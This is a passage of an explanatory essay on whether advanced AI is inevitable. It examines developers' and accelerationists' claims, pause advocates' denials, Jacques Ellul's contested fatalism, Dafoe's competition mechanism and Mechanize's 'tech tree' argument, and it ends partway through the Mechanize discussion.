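# Is advanced AI inevitable? The claims of AI developers, the denial by pause advocates, and the charge of fatalism

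## What is in dispute when advanced AI is called inevitable?

To call advanced artificial intelligence (AI) inevitable is to claim that someone will build it whatever anyone now decides. Some AI developers and politicians make this claim. Campaigners who want to halt development reject it, arguing that building advanced AI is a political decision and that societies can refuse. The dispute matters in practice because, if the claim is true, there is little point in debating a ban.

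"Advanced AI" usually refers to either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI has no agreed definition. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. OpenAI defines it in more commercial terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Someone could think AGI is inevitable and superintelligence is avoidable, so it matters which one a speaker means.

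Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable systems, are one party to the dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2024 of a "path to the Intelligence Age", and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that a path implies a destination that existed before anyone chose to walk. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible, and they reject regulation, as *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes. Their view is about what ought to happen, and does not by itself imply that it will. Some governments speak of a race. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a US administration that sees its AI industry as critical to American leadership and military dominance, and a Chinese state that puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the training of systems more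 capable than the existing ones, opposes all of these parties, as do the campaigns for an international treaty to the same effect.

### What the word runs together

Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found talk of inevitability throughout. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers.

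Leach groups these remarks under one heading, which fairly describes the mood, but they are different claims and need different evidence. Dally was talking about software that already existed, and it is hard to disagree with him, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. It does not follow that anyone will train a far more powerful system, which would take enormous amounts of data, energy and equipment. Blumenthal was talking about the future, but he was making a political forecast. He doubted that anyone would stop the rush, which is a weaker claim than saying that no one could.

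Timing causes a further confusion. A person can be sure that someone will eventually build superintelligence and have no idea whether that will take five years or two hundred. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, a point at which progress becomes so fast that human life as we know it ends. Fisher and Severini recount that Vinge thought the event more certain than the technical processes that would produce it. The claim that superintelligence will come eventually is compatible with any delay, so it gives no reason to reject one. A pause may change only the date. Anyone who rejects a pause on the ground that AI is inevitable therefore needs a further premise, either that nobody can bring about a delay or that a delay would be worth nothing.

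Whether advanced AI can be prevented also depends on who tries to prevent it. One company that stops may change little except its own market share, but more might change if all the companies stopped together or the governments with power over them made them stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose their influence to AI little by little, relays a similar argument that economic and military competition can keep the overall outcome on course even though each competitor is free, for a while, to make an uncompetitive choice. In the same way, when the front rows stand at a concert, everyone behind them who wants to see must stand too, though the whole hall could sit down.

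This ambiguity also helps reconcile two claims that Leach treats as contradictory. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, and the same industry warned that anything but light regulation would stall it. Both can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but could be stalled in America. In that case, though, "inevitable" means only that AI will advance whatever "we" decide, rather than whatever anyone decides, so the claim depends heavily on who "we" are.

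Lastly, a speaker may mean that the consequences of AI are inevitable, rather than its development. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes an October 2025 video lecture in which Senator Bernie Sanders took it as common ground that AI will transform the country. He said people disagree about what the impacts will be and who will gain or lose by them. Sanders took the arrival of the technology as given and treated its effects as a matter for legislation, with remedies that included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

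### Fatalism, technological determinism and outcome determinism

Critics of the inevitability claim often call it fatalism, or determinism, as if the two were the same charge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers mostly use "fatalism" for the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, while in ordinary speech the word means resignation. A third sense matters for AI, namely that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, so deciding about it is pointless. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes nearly this view and finds it barely coherent on the face of it.

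In an old example, a sick man reasons that he is fated either to recover or not to, and that the fated outcome will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not call one. Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument. The Stoic Chrysippus had a good answer, which was that the man may be fated to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor.

The same answer applies to AI with little change. If it is true today that someone will build superintelligence in 2035, it is true because investors will pay for it, engineers will do the work and governments will allow it. The truth of the forecast doesn't show that those decisions make no difference. A forecaster who puts the probability at 99% is therefore a fatalist only if she also claims that nobody's decision could have changed the outcome. A single engineer may be right that her own resignation would change nothing, but that leaves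 open what a thousand resignations or a law would do.

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, determines the shape of society, or both. Someone who says that payments were always going to move to the phone, and that shops and pensioners will have to adapt, is talking like a technological determinist. That account leaves out the banks and legislators whose decisions made cash harder to use. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weaker form, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum has the greater influence.

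Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, distinguishes two versions of technological determinism, following the political scientist Bruce Bimber. In the "nomological" version, technology drives social change in predictable, law-like ways. In the "normative" version, technology advances on its own largely because societies have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency, profit and the like, and leave the choice of technologies to innovators and markets. Dotson places the French thinker Jacques Ellul on the normative side. The difference matters because societies might take up a decision they have neglected, but they cannot change a law of nature.

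Dotson is interested in how the belief affects those who hold it. People who assume that engineers ought to build whatever they can will stop deliberating about technology and start adapting to it, and technology then really does develop without their direction. Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, where talk of "agribusiness" as the next stage of development helped to justify the government's push towards large, centralised farms. Dotson also argues that if the assumption were true, every economically feasible invention would come into being, yet promising technologies have failed. Those failures refute a universal law, but they are much weaker evidence against a claim about one particular technology that many rich and powerful actors badly want.

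Outcome determinism is a narrower thesis, that once a technology exists, its main effects are fixed. A father who says that a television in the house will end conversation at dinner, however the family uses it, is an outcome determinist about televisions. He need not think that the family will buy one, and he may be saying this to stop them from doing so.

The example shows that whether anyone will build a technology and whether its effects are fixed are independent questions. Jedlička cites an image from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People choose twice, first when they make the invention and then when they adopt it. One can deny either choice without denying the other, which gives four possible positions.

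| | Its main effects are fixed once it exists | Its main effects remain open |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone will build it whatever anyone decides** | There is nothing to decide. People can only wait for it, gladly or in dread. | The only decisions left are about how to shape and use it. |
| **People can refuse to build it** | Everything depends on the one decision whether to build. | People decide twice, first whether to build it and then what to do with it. |

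The table does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive regardless and cure every disease belongs in the same cell as someone who expects it to arrive regardless and kill everyone. A person may also occupy one cell for AGI and another for superintelligence, and positions can shift with time. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Leach quotes, held that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as equipment, investment and habit build up. On his view, a technology's effects may be open in its first decade and nearly fixed by its fifth.

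### Two ways of denying it

People who deny that advanced AI is inevitable may mean one of two different things. Sceptics think it will not work as promised. Pause advocates think it would work, or might well, and that people must therefore decide not to build it.

Fisher and Severini contrast the sceptics with "transformationalists", who think it certain or likely that AGI is on the horizon and will change society profoundly. *Making AI Inevitable* mainly argues that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute, because the two camps disagree about the history of technology and how far anyone can use it to predict the future. They differ on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we would recognise it; over what period it makes sense to predict technology at all; and whether innovation will keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace, or stall.

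The dispute over the historical pattern of progress is older than computers. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled, and predicted that progress would look like a "straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, makes a more careful version of the argument. He argues that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off, but that each is succeeded by a technology with a steeper curve, so total growth remains exponential. Kurzweil traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same record shows the middle of one large S-curve that will also flatten. Forecasts based on either curve can be wrong. Modis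 fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising.

Economists have given the sceptics a better argument. Innovation runs into bottlenecks, and if these grow faster than the ideas that overcome them, progress slows however clever the latest invention. Fisher and Severini cite one estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. They conclude that the heavier burden of proof lies on the transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions, and that those who claim certainty are relying on something closer to faith than to science. This seems right against Vinge and Kurzweil, but it has less force against a developer who merely thinks AGI probable, as Fisher and Severini allow. Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about where the curve of progress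 is heading, but neither curve accounts for the possibility that people will decide to stop.

Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and what AI systems can do in 2026 has weakened the sceptics' denial. That denial rested partly on the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from what humans do will not outperform humans. AI systems have since proved mathematical theorems that no human had proved. Leach, writing in March 2026, maintains that AI models, however large, do not know or learn anything and only predict. Even if that correctly describes how they work, it has become a poor guide to what they will be unable to do. Some grounds for scepticism remain. Progress may still level off, though at a higher level than the sceptics expected, and no test result can refute the philosopher John Searle's view that real intelligence must be biological. But a machine that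 can do a scientist's work will have much the same effect on the world whether or not it is intelligent in Searle's sense.

None of this counts against the pause advocates, who deny that advanced AI is inevitable while assuming that it would work. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, told Carnegie Council in an interview that people talk about AI as if it were the weather, where all one can do is decide whether to take an umbrella. She said that people build AI and have options, "starting with the option of not building it". Leach combines this view with scepticism, holding both that the promised machines will never live up to their billing and that a few powerful people are choosing to pursue them. The combination is consistent but a little unstable, because a legislator persuaded by the sceptics may want rules against the harms that AI does now but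 has little reason to negotiate a treaty against a machine they expect never to work. Progress in AI also widens the gap between the two positions, since each new capability weakens the sceptics' forecast and gives pause advocates more to worry about.

Pause advocates agree with many of the developers they oppose about what the technology could do. They disagree about whether anyone can stop it, and what people believe about that is part of the evidence. By 1993 Vinge had added competition to his reasons for expecting the singularity, arguing that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini, by contrast, write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be in large part because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Jedlička compares this to the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound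 bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The customers need not be foolish, since each is right about what the others will do. But governments now prevent most such runs, chiefly by insuring deposits, which gives each customer a reason to stop expecting the others to run.

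## Did Jacques Ellul think technology could not be stopped?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history of law and institutions in Bordeaux, and most people who know his name associate it with one idea, that nobody can stop technology. Critics have held this against him for sixty years. Samuel Matlack, writing in The New Atlantis (2015), an American journal about science and society, reports a common complaint that Ellul's argument sinks at times into "angsty fatalism". Wauzzinski (1994), in *Technological Pessimism*, reads him as describing a prison that surrounds and defines everyone in it. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012), however, argues that he was perhaps less deterministic and less fatalistic than this. Ellul rejected the charge in print, and whether he was right to do so depends on what he had argued.

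### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's main book on the subject came out in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The English title is a little misleading, because Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time. These include machines, but also filing systems, training plans for sprinters and ways of interrogating suspects. Willem Vanderburg, an engineer who prepared Ellul's *Perspectives on Our Age* from radio interviews recorded in 1979, points out that everybody knows what a technique of public relations is, while a "technology of public relations" sounds like nonsense. He says people arrive at a technique by studying an activity, building a model of it, finding the conditions under which the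 model works best, and then reorganising the activity to match.

People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought that in older societies these were local, slow to change, and limited by custom and religion. In the modern period people began to look for the one best means in every field at once. So a large part of what he was describing is a habit of mind. Vanderburg recalls that as a doctoral student, when his engineering faculty considered him one of its radicals, he read a chapter and a half of *The Technological Society* and found it the best description he had ever read of how his own mind worked. This bears on the charge of fatalism because people can lose a habit of mind, though seldom just by deciding to.

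### Automatism, self-augmentation and autonomy

Ellul lists several characteristics of modern technique, and three of them do most to suggest that nobody can stop it.

"Automatism" concerns the choice between methods. Ellul argues that once people have measured what each method achieves, one is plainly the best and there is nothing left to choose. He compares this to arithmetic, where nobody decides whether four is greater than three. He gives the example of surgeons who become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible. In his view, whether to perform it is then no longer a matter of choice. The person who "chooses" the most efficient method is only registering a result, which a machine could do just as well.

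The example is weaker than it looks, because patients refuse operations that surgeons could perform, and insurers refuse to pay for them. Efficiency also depends on the aim. The operation that adds most years to a patient's life may not be the one that leaves her in least pain, and she cannot decide by measurement which of these to care about. Ellul's best reply is that people in a technical society have mostly stopped arguing about aims and go by whatever they can measure. That may well be true of many hospitals, but it is a claim about how people behave and is not certain in the way arithmetic is.

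Ellul used "self-augmentation" to describe how technique grows. He thought it had reached a stage at which it progresses almost without decisive human intervention. In his view, people still contribute, but no particular person's contribution is decisive, because thousands of people make small improvements that add up to more than the work of the inventor whose name ends up on the machine. He stated two laws: technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it tends to grow geometrically, because a discovery in one branch finds uses in several others.

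Ellul uses the English textile industry to illustrate how techniques link together. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a mechanical loom to use it up. Nobody planned the sequence, because each inventor was responding to a shortage or surplus that the previous invention had caused.

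Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more recent example in a 2025 interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Researchers had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so if one researcher had missed a breakthrough, another would probably have made it soon after. Both examples explain why inventions do not depend on particular inventors, but they give much less support to Ellul's law of irreversibility, which concerns whether a whole society could give up a technique it already has.

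Ellul uses "autonomy" to mean that people judge technique by technical standards alone. He begins with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management and treated the factory as a closed organism and an end in itself. His most convincing example is the police. Officers who want to be efficient will want independence from politicians, public opinion and finally the law, and the public comes to care more about whether police work gets results than whether it is legal. Moralists can still discuss moral questions, but they get no hearing on technical ones. Ellul also compares a human being to a metal slug dropped into a slot machine, because the slug starts the operation without taking part in it.

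Historians of technology have objected to this way of talking. Schneider, in *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*, quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen". Marx thought that people who treat technology as an agent excuse themselves from making decisions and come to feel politically powerless. Dafoe recounts that a generation of scholars looked for evidence that technology drove people's decisions and found only people's ideas and interests.

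This complaint about Ellul's prose is fair, since he writes for pages as if technique itself acts on people. I don't think it weakens the argument much.

The police example can be described in terms of what people want. Officers want results, ministers want credit for them, and voters want to feel safe. Any of them could act otherwise, but usually none does. Vanderburg explains Ellul's "much misunderstood" claim in a similar way. People develop technique, and technique influences people in turn. Where technique's influence is the stronger of the two, people lose much of the freedom they would need to intervene. He speaks of "a measure of autonomy", which is much less than the slot machine comparison suggests.

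### Where rivalry comes in

Ellul brings in rivalry mainly to explain what happens to people who refuse technique, and his argument up to this point does not depend on it. He writes that people who insist on traditional or moral means enter a contest they are bound to lose. Accepting technique may let them win, but only if they give up the freedom they might have wanted to defend.

Ellul extends this to countries, and holds that only a technical force can resist another. His example is propaganda. He argues that a government whose people are the target of a skilled propagandist will fail if it tries to educate them or appeals to culture or religion, and has to reply with propaganda of its own. He had held a similar view since the war. In "Victoire d'Hitler?", an article of June 1945, he argued that the democracies had defeated Hitler partly by adopting his methods, above all the state's total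 mobilisation of its people and economy.

Ellul's example closest to the present dispute about AI is the atomic bomb. He argued that nuclear research had to produce a bomb before an industrial power plant, because a bomb is much easier to make. He then stated a general rule that people use every technique, good or evil, as soon as it is available, and quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

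Soustelle's conclusion does not follow from his premise, since people leave many possible things undone. His remark sounds convincing because the listener supplies a missing premise. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb, and many French politicians thought that France could not do without one. If so, the bomb was necessary because other powers had it, and its mere possibility would not have been enough.

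Firms play a smaller part in Ellul's account. Competition between them does not drive technique, and the pursuit of profit can even get in its way. Ellul noted that communists attacked capitalism for holding technique back, because a company will shelve an invention that makes no profit, or keep it to itself. He took this complaint as a sign of automatism, since the communists assumed that the better system is the one that adopts every technical advance.

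This separates Ellul from people who rely on the race argument, the argument that one may as well build a technology because someone else will. That argument would no longer hold if all the rivals signed a treaty and kept to it. Ellul would still have expected trouble, because people who admire efficiency above everything else won't want to refuse a technology, even when a treaty has removed the penalty for refusing.

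### Ellul's denial of fatalism

Ellul himself discussed "fatalism" in his foreword to the revised American edition of 1964. He expected readers to conclude that people are helpless if everything happens as he describes, and he thought this reasoning was backwards. He wrote that if each of us gives up responsibility for values, settles for a trivial existence with adaptation and success as the only goals, and does not even consider making a stand, then everything will happen as the book describes, and the forces at work will be "transformed into inevitabilities".

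The inevitability is thus conditional on people giving up. Ellul added that he did not think people today are less free than their ancestors, whom taboos and rites hemmed in on every side. Different things constrain them now. Freedom, as he understood it, consists in overcoming such constraints, and the first step is to become aware of them. He also named three events that would upset his forecast:

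1. A general war might destroy so much that no technological society remained.
2. Enough people might become aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives, and resolve to change the course of events.
3. God might intervene.

As to how people were to overcome technique, he wrote that he did not yet know.

Ellul's denial is consistent with his argument. He can say both that technique will take over if nobody resists and that it may not if enough people do. Most of the book describes what happens while people go on preferring efficiency to everything else. In the old example of the sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor, Ellul is predicting that the man will die if he does nothing, which does not make calling a doctor pointless.

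But Ellul also explains at length why people will not resist. The last part of *The Technological Society* describes what he calls human techniques, such as propaganda, schooling, vocational guidance and mass entertainment, which fit people to a technical society so well that they hardly notice what they have lost. If he is right about this, the condition in the foreword is almost certain to hold. He also holds that only a technical force can resist a technical force, so resisters who organised themselves well enough to win would presumably have become technicians themselves.

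Ellul has a partial answer. He noticed what was happening, and Vanderburg noticed it after reading a chapter and a half, so the human techniques evidently do not work on everybody. But this does not show that millions of people could become aware too, and then act together without building the sort of organisation that Ellul distrusted.

Ellul's account is also hard to test. He says in the foreword that a sociologist cannot take account of particular individuals' decisions, even ones that might alter the course of society, because nobody can foresee them. This is a reasonable limit, but it means that continued technical progress will confirm his account, while a successful refusal would be an exception he had allowed for. A scientific forecast that fits both results is not worth much. A warning is different, since the person giving it hopes that events will go the other way, and Vanderburg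 reports that Ellul would have preferred to be proved wrong.

Ellul apparently saw no tension here. Soustelle made his remark in 1960, so Ellul must have added it for the later edition, in which he also denied being a fatalist. The most reasonable reading is that he was very pessimistic about whether people would resist, but did not think resistance would be futile. Vanderburg objects even to the word "pessimist". He writes that nobody accuses a thermostat of bashing the heating system, although it constantly checks the temperature against the one that people want. This is a good defence of criticism in general, but it is a bit generous to Ellul, who gave his readers far more reasons to expect defeat than criticism requires.

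### Resistance in the later books

In his later books Ellul called for resistance more openly, but he did not become much more hopeful that it would succeed. *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969) ends with a call to revolt. Langdon Winner, in an essay published by the International Jacques Ellul Society (2024), quotes it as one of the moments when active resistance seems uppermost in Ellul's thoughts. Ellul writes there of "the lure of a vain political revolution" and says that people must rebel against a technological revolution. He thought political revolution vain because the new rulers keep the old administration and police and usually run them more efficiently. He says that people have no legacy to fall back on for the rebellion he did want, and must start everything afresh.

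Around 1980 he made this more definite with what he called an ethics of non-power, which asks people to agree not to do everything they are able to do. This is the direct opposite of Soustelle's maxim. Non-power is different from powerlessness. A country that could build the bomb and decides not to is doing what Ellul recommended, but a country with no physicists has no such choice to make.

The refusal is more personal in *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988). In a passage quoted in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023), Ellul extends conscientious objection from military service to all the demands that society makes on its members. He acted on some of this himself in the 1970s, when he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against the French state's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism. According to Vanderburg, he summed up his life's work as "Think globally and act locally".

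*The Technological Bluff*, also from 1988, is harder to reconcile with the foreword. The "bluff" is the assumption that technical progress is good provided that people use it rightly. According to a review from the Acton Institute, an American think tank, Ellul considers it a myth that people can choose to use technique rightly. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, are right to treat this as a separate thesis from autonomy and determinism, because it concerns what happens once people have a technique. Ellul had long argued that nobody can keep the good effects of a technical advance and discard the bad ones. This is close to outcome determinism, and a person who believes it has more reason to ask whether to develop a technique at all.

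But Ellul became more pessimistic during the 1980s. In *Changer de révolution* (1982), he thought that small computers gave people a brief opportunity to decentralise work and government. Six years later, he judged that this opportunity had been lost and that the technical system had escaped human direction for good. This is the nearest he came to the view that critics attribute to him. He did not think the system would last forever, since he expected its growth to end in disorder, and he closed his 1988 book by urging readers to look for and use little cracks of freedom. But if the system has escaped for good, using these freedoms will not stop it.

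### Winner and Bimber on autonomy and determinism

Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) partly tries to explain how technology could get out of control when only people are there to control it. One of his answers is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. An electricity company that has built too many power stations, for instance, will try to persuade its customers to use more electricity, and may also try to influence its regulators. People still make all the decisions, but they make them to keep the equipment in use rather than to meet the needs it was built for.

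Winner also stressed drift, in which people introduce one technology after another without knowing what will follow. Dafoe recalls Winner's image of a "sea of unintended consequences". On this view, nobody has chosen the overall course and no law has fixed it. Winner's remedy was what he called epistemological Luddism, which means taking a technology apart or doing without it for a while to find out how people have come to depend on it. For example, a town might close its centre to cars for a month to see which journeys people miss. The proposal makes sense only if people can still stop using the technology.

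Dotson took the distinction between nomological and normative versions from Bimber, who in 1990 also described a third version, based on unintended consequences. Bimber argued that only the nomological, law-governed version should be called technological determinism. He excluded the third version because wars and tax reforms also have unintended consequences, and the normative version because people might come to value something else.

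Ellul's account is normative, so by this standard he is not strictly a technological determinist. One of the laws he stated, that progress is irreversible, sounds nomological, but he restricted it to "a given civilisation". It describes what happens as long as people keep the values of the civilisation they have, so it is more consistent with the foreword than it first appears.

### Dafoe's mechanism

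Dafoe's 2015 typology is broader than Bimber's. He treats a claim as more deterministic the more weight it gives to technology's own tendencies and its power to shape society. One kind of claim concerns "technological politics", in which people pursue political goals through design. The builders of the Paris boulevards, on the usual account, wanted cavalry to be able to reach riots quickly. Another concerns "technological momentum", in which past investment makes it costly to change direction, as in American cities laid out for cars. A third kind concerns unintended consequences, and the last concerns very long trends, such as the growth over centuries in civilisations' energy use.

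Scholars who study particular decisions at close range tend to find that people had a choice, and those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He imagines an observer who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead, and whom experts on wind and waves dismiss because he can't say how the moon moves water. The observer is right about the pattern, but he does owe them an explanation. Dafoe's explanation for the long trends in technology is what he calls military–economic adaptationism. It works as follows:

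1. A new technology becomes available, and each group is free to adopt it, adapt it or ignore it.
2. At least one group adopts it in a form that brings more wealth or military strength.
3. That group puts pressure on the others, by outcompeting them in trade or by threatening them.
4. Each of the others must then adopt the technology too, or lose resources to those who have.
5. In the long run, most of the groups that survive are ones that adopted it, whatever their members would have preferred.

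Dafoe accepts the image of technology as an open door that people may decline to walk through, but he adds that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the regime brought the gunsmiths together, paid them not to make guns, and kept to a feudal way of life for over two hundred years. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's claim that the Japanese forgot how to make guns is too strong. The historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers kept large numbers of them to drive animals off their crops. But Dafoe's argument depends only on the weaker claim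 that Japan fell far behind in military technology and could not stay there once a stronger power arrived.

Competition usually works less visibly than this. Leaders can foresee defeat and adopt a technology before anyone attacks, much as aircraft designers use a wind tunnel to find a bad wing without crashing a plane. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. It explains why a historian reading cabinet minutes may find plenty of talk about national greatness but no mention of an invading army. It also makes the theory too easy to apply, because one can always say that people adopted something out of fear of a rival, even if they had no rival in mind.

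Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised a version of this worry. He argued that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it hardly plans its cities or housing policy around defending itself against France. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined considerably, but thought that appeals to national security still influence domestic politics, and gave the example of Britain's electricity supply. According to the historian Thomas Hughes, local power stations under local control suited British ideas of democracy. They lasted until about the Second World War, when the extra cost became too much and the country switched to a national system.

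*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) provides more systematic evidence, covering how countries adopted new technologies over some two hundred years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states, and Milner and Solstad argue that this was because leaders wanted to avoid being open to attack or coercion. This supports the third and fourth steps of the mechanism. It shows that competition speeds up adoption, but not that countries that hold back cannot survive.

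Dafoe's mechanism does not imply that every technology is unstoppable. It works only if somebody takes the second step and the technology benefits whoever adopts it. An agreement that kept everyone from taking that step would prevent the later ones. Dafoe's thesis also adds a layer of selection above the military and economic ones, because a society can beat all its rivals and still ruin the environment it depends on. The pressure may also take a long time to arrive. The Tokugawa lasted two and a half centuries, partly because the sea protected them, and a delay of that length would matter a great deal to the people alive during it.

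Dafoe and Ellul differ about why refusing a technology is hard. Dafoe thinks people may want to refuse but find that they would lose too much to a rival, whereas Ellul thought most people would not want to refuse. Neither concludes that people should stop trying. Dafoe says that people who hope to shape history need to know where structural forces will resist them, so that they can direct their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

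### Four tests for anyone who calls a technology unstoppable

These accounts suggest four questions to put to a speaker, and someone may answer yes to one of them and no to the next.

| | The fatalism attributed to Ellul | Ellul's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| **Does technology advance regardless of what people want?** | Yes. | It advances regardless of what any one person wants, but largely because most people want what it offers. |
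| **Could a collective decision stop it?** | No. | Yes in 1964, if enough people became aware of the threat and resolved to act. By 1988 he thought the chance had gone. |
| **Are its effects fixed?** | Yes. | Mostly. Nobody can foresee all of them, and nobody can keep the good ones and drop the bad. |
| **Is resistance pointless?** | Yes. | No. |

The view attributed to Ellul counts as fatalism on every line. The view he stated comes close to fatalism only on the third, where his answer hardly changed over thirty years. He is easy to misread on the first. He thought a lone objector would lose, but he also thought that people in a society where nearly everyone admires efficiency are getting more or less what they want, and that technology would change direction if they came to admire something else.

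The critics have their best evidence in the second line. Even in 1964 Ellul did not expect governments to make the decision. In *The Political Illusion* (1965) he argued that politicians mostly approve what their technical experts have already decided, so by "collective" he meant many people who had changed their minds, not a vote in parliament. Someone who trusts governments more than Ellul did could accept much of his sociology and still think a law or treaty might work.

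In his answers of 1988, Ellul held both that people could no longer redirect the system and that they should go on resisting it. These views are consistent because he saw a purpose in resistance besides stopping the system. He thought that a person who refuses to go along stays free, whatever happens to everyone else. Someone who wants to resist a technology only because it might kill everyone cannot give that reason. If they came to believe that no collective decision could stop the technology, they would have to conclude that resistance was pointless unless it could at least delay it.

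## Why do AI developers and accelerationists call advanced AI inevitable?

Ellul thought technique was hard to refuse because most people want what it offers, but the AI developers and accelerationists who call advanced AI inevitable usually give other reasons. Some say that people discover technologies in an order nobody chooses, or even that physics favours the growth of intelligence. Others say that AI is worth too much money for anyone to leave it alone, or that a rival will build it if they don't. Most of them combine these reasons, which can make their case sound stronger than it is, because evidence for one reason often doesn't support the others.

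### Discovery and the "tech tree"

The fullest statement of the case comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Its three founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, as Fortune reported. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and reject the common picture of it as a ship's captain who can choose a course. Banning some technologies and promoting others, they argue, "will only delay the inevitable". They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides.

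Barnett and colleagues defend four theses, beginning with the claim that people discover the "tech tree" rather than forge it. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Independent inventors also tend to invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Societies with no contact also develop the same things, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation, currency and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

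Even if this history is right, a dependency tree shows only which technologies must come before others, not whether anyone will develop a particular one. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and no one tried to stop them. Their case is good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little, but it would be evidence about a general ban only if someone had tried to stop them both and failed. The GPT-4 example is limited in the same way, since it shows only how fast a willing company moves once it has the means.

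Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply to Mechanize. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models that each serve a single user, so he also has a business that depends on the answer. He argues that particular decisions brought AI forward by decades. Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, when it could have made more money by keeping it secret. Donors paid for OpenAI's early research without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago may be overstating the effect, but if he is even roughly right, when a technology arrives depends a good deal on people's choices. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, because they never claimed that the date was fixed.

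They claim that people can't refuse a technology for good, and they address cases in which people apparently have. They say Americans could turn against nuclear power because coal, gas and oil did the same job nearly as cheaply. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. They admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that people have been able to refuse it for only about one generation. So they end with a narrower thesis, that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

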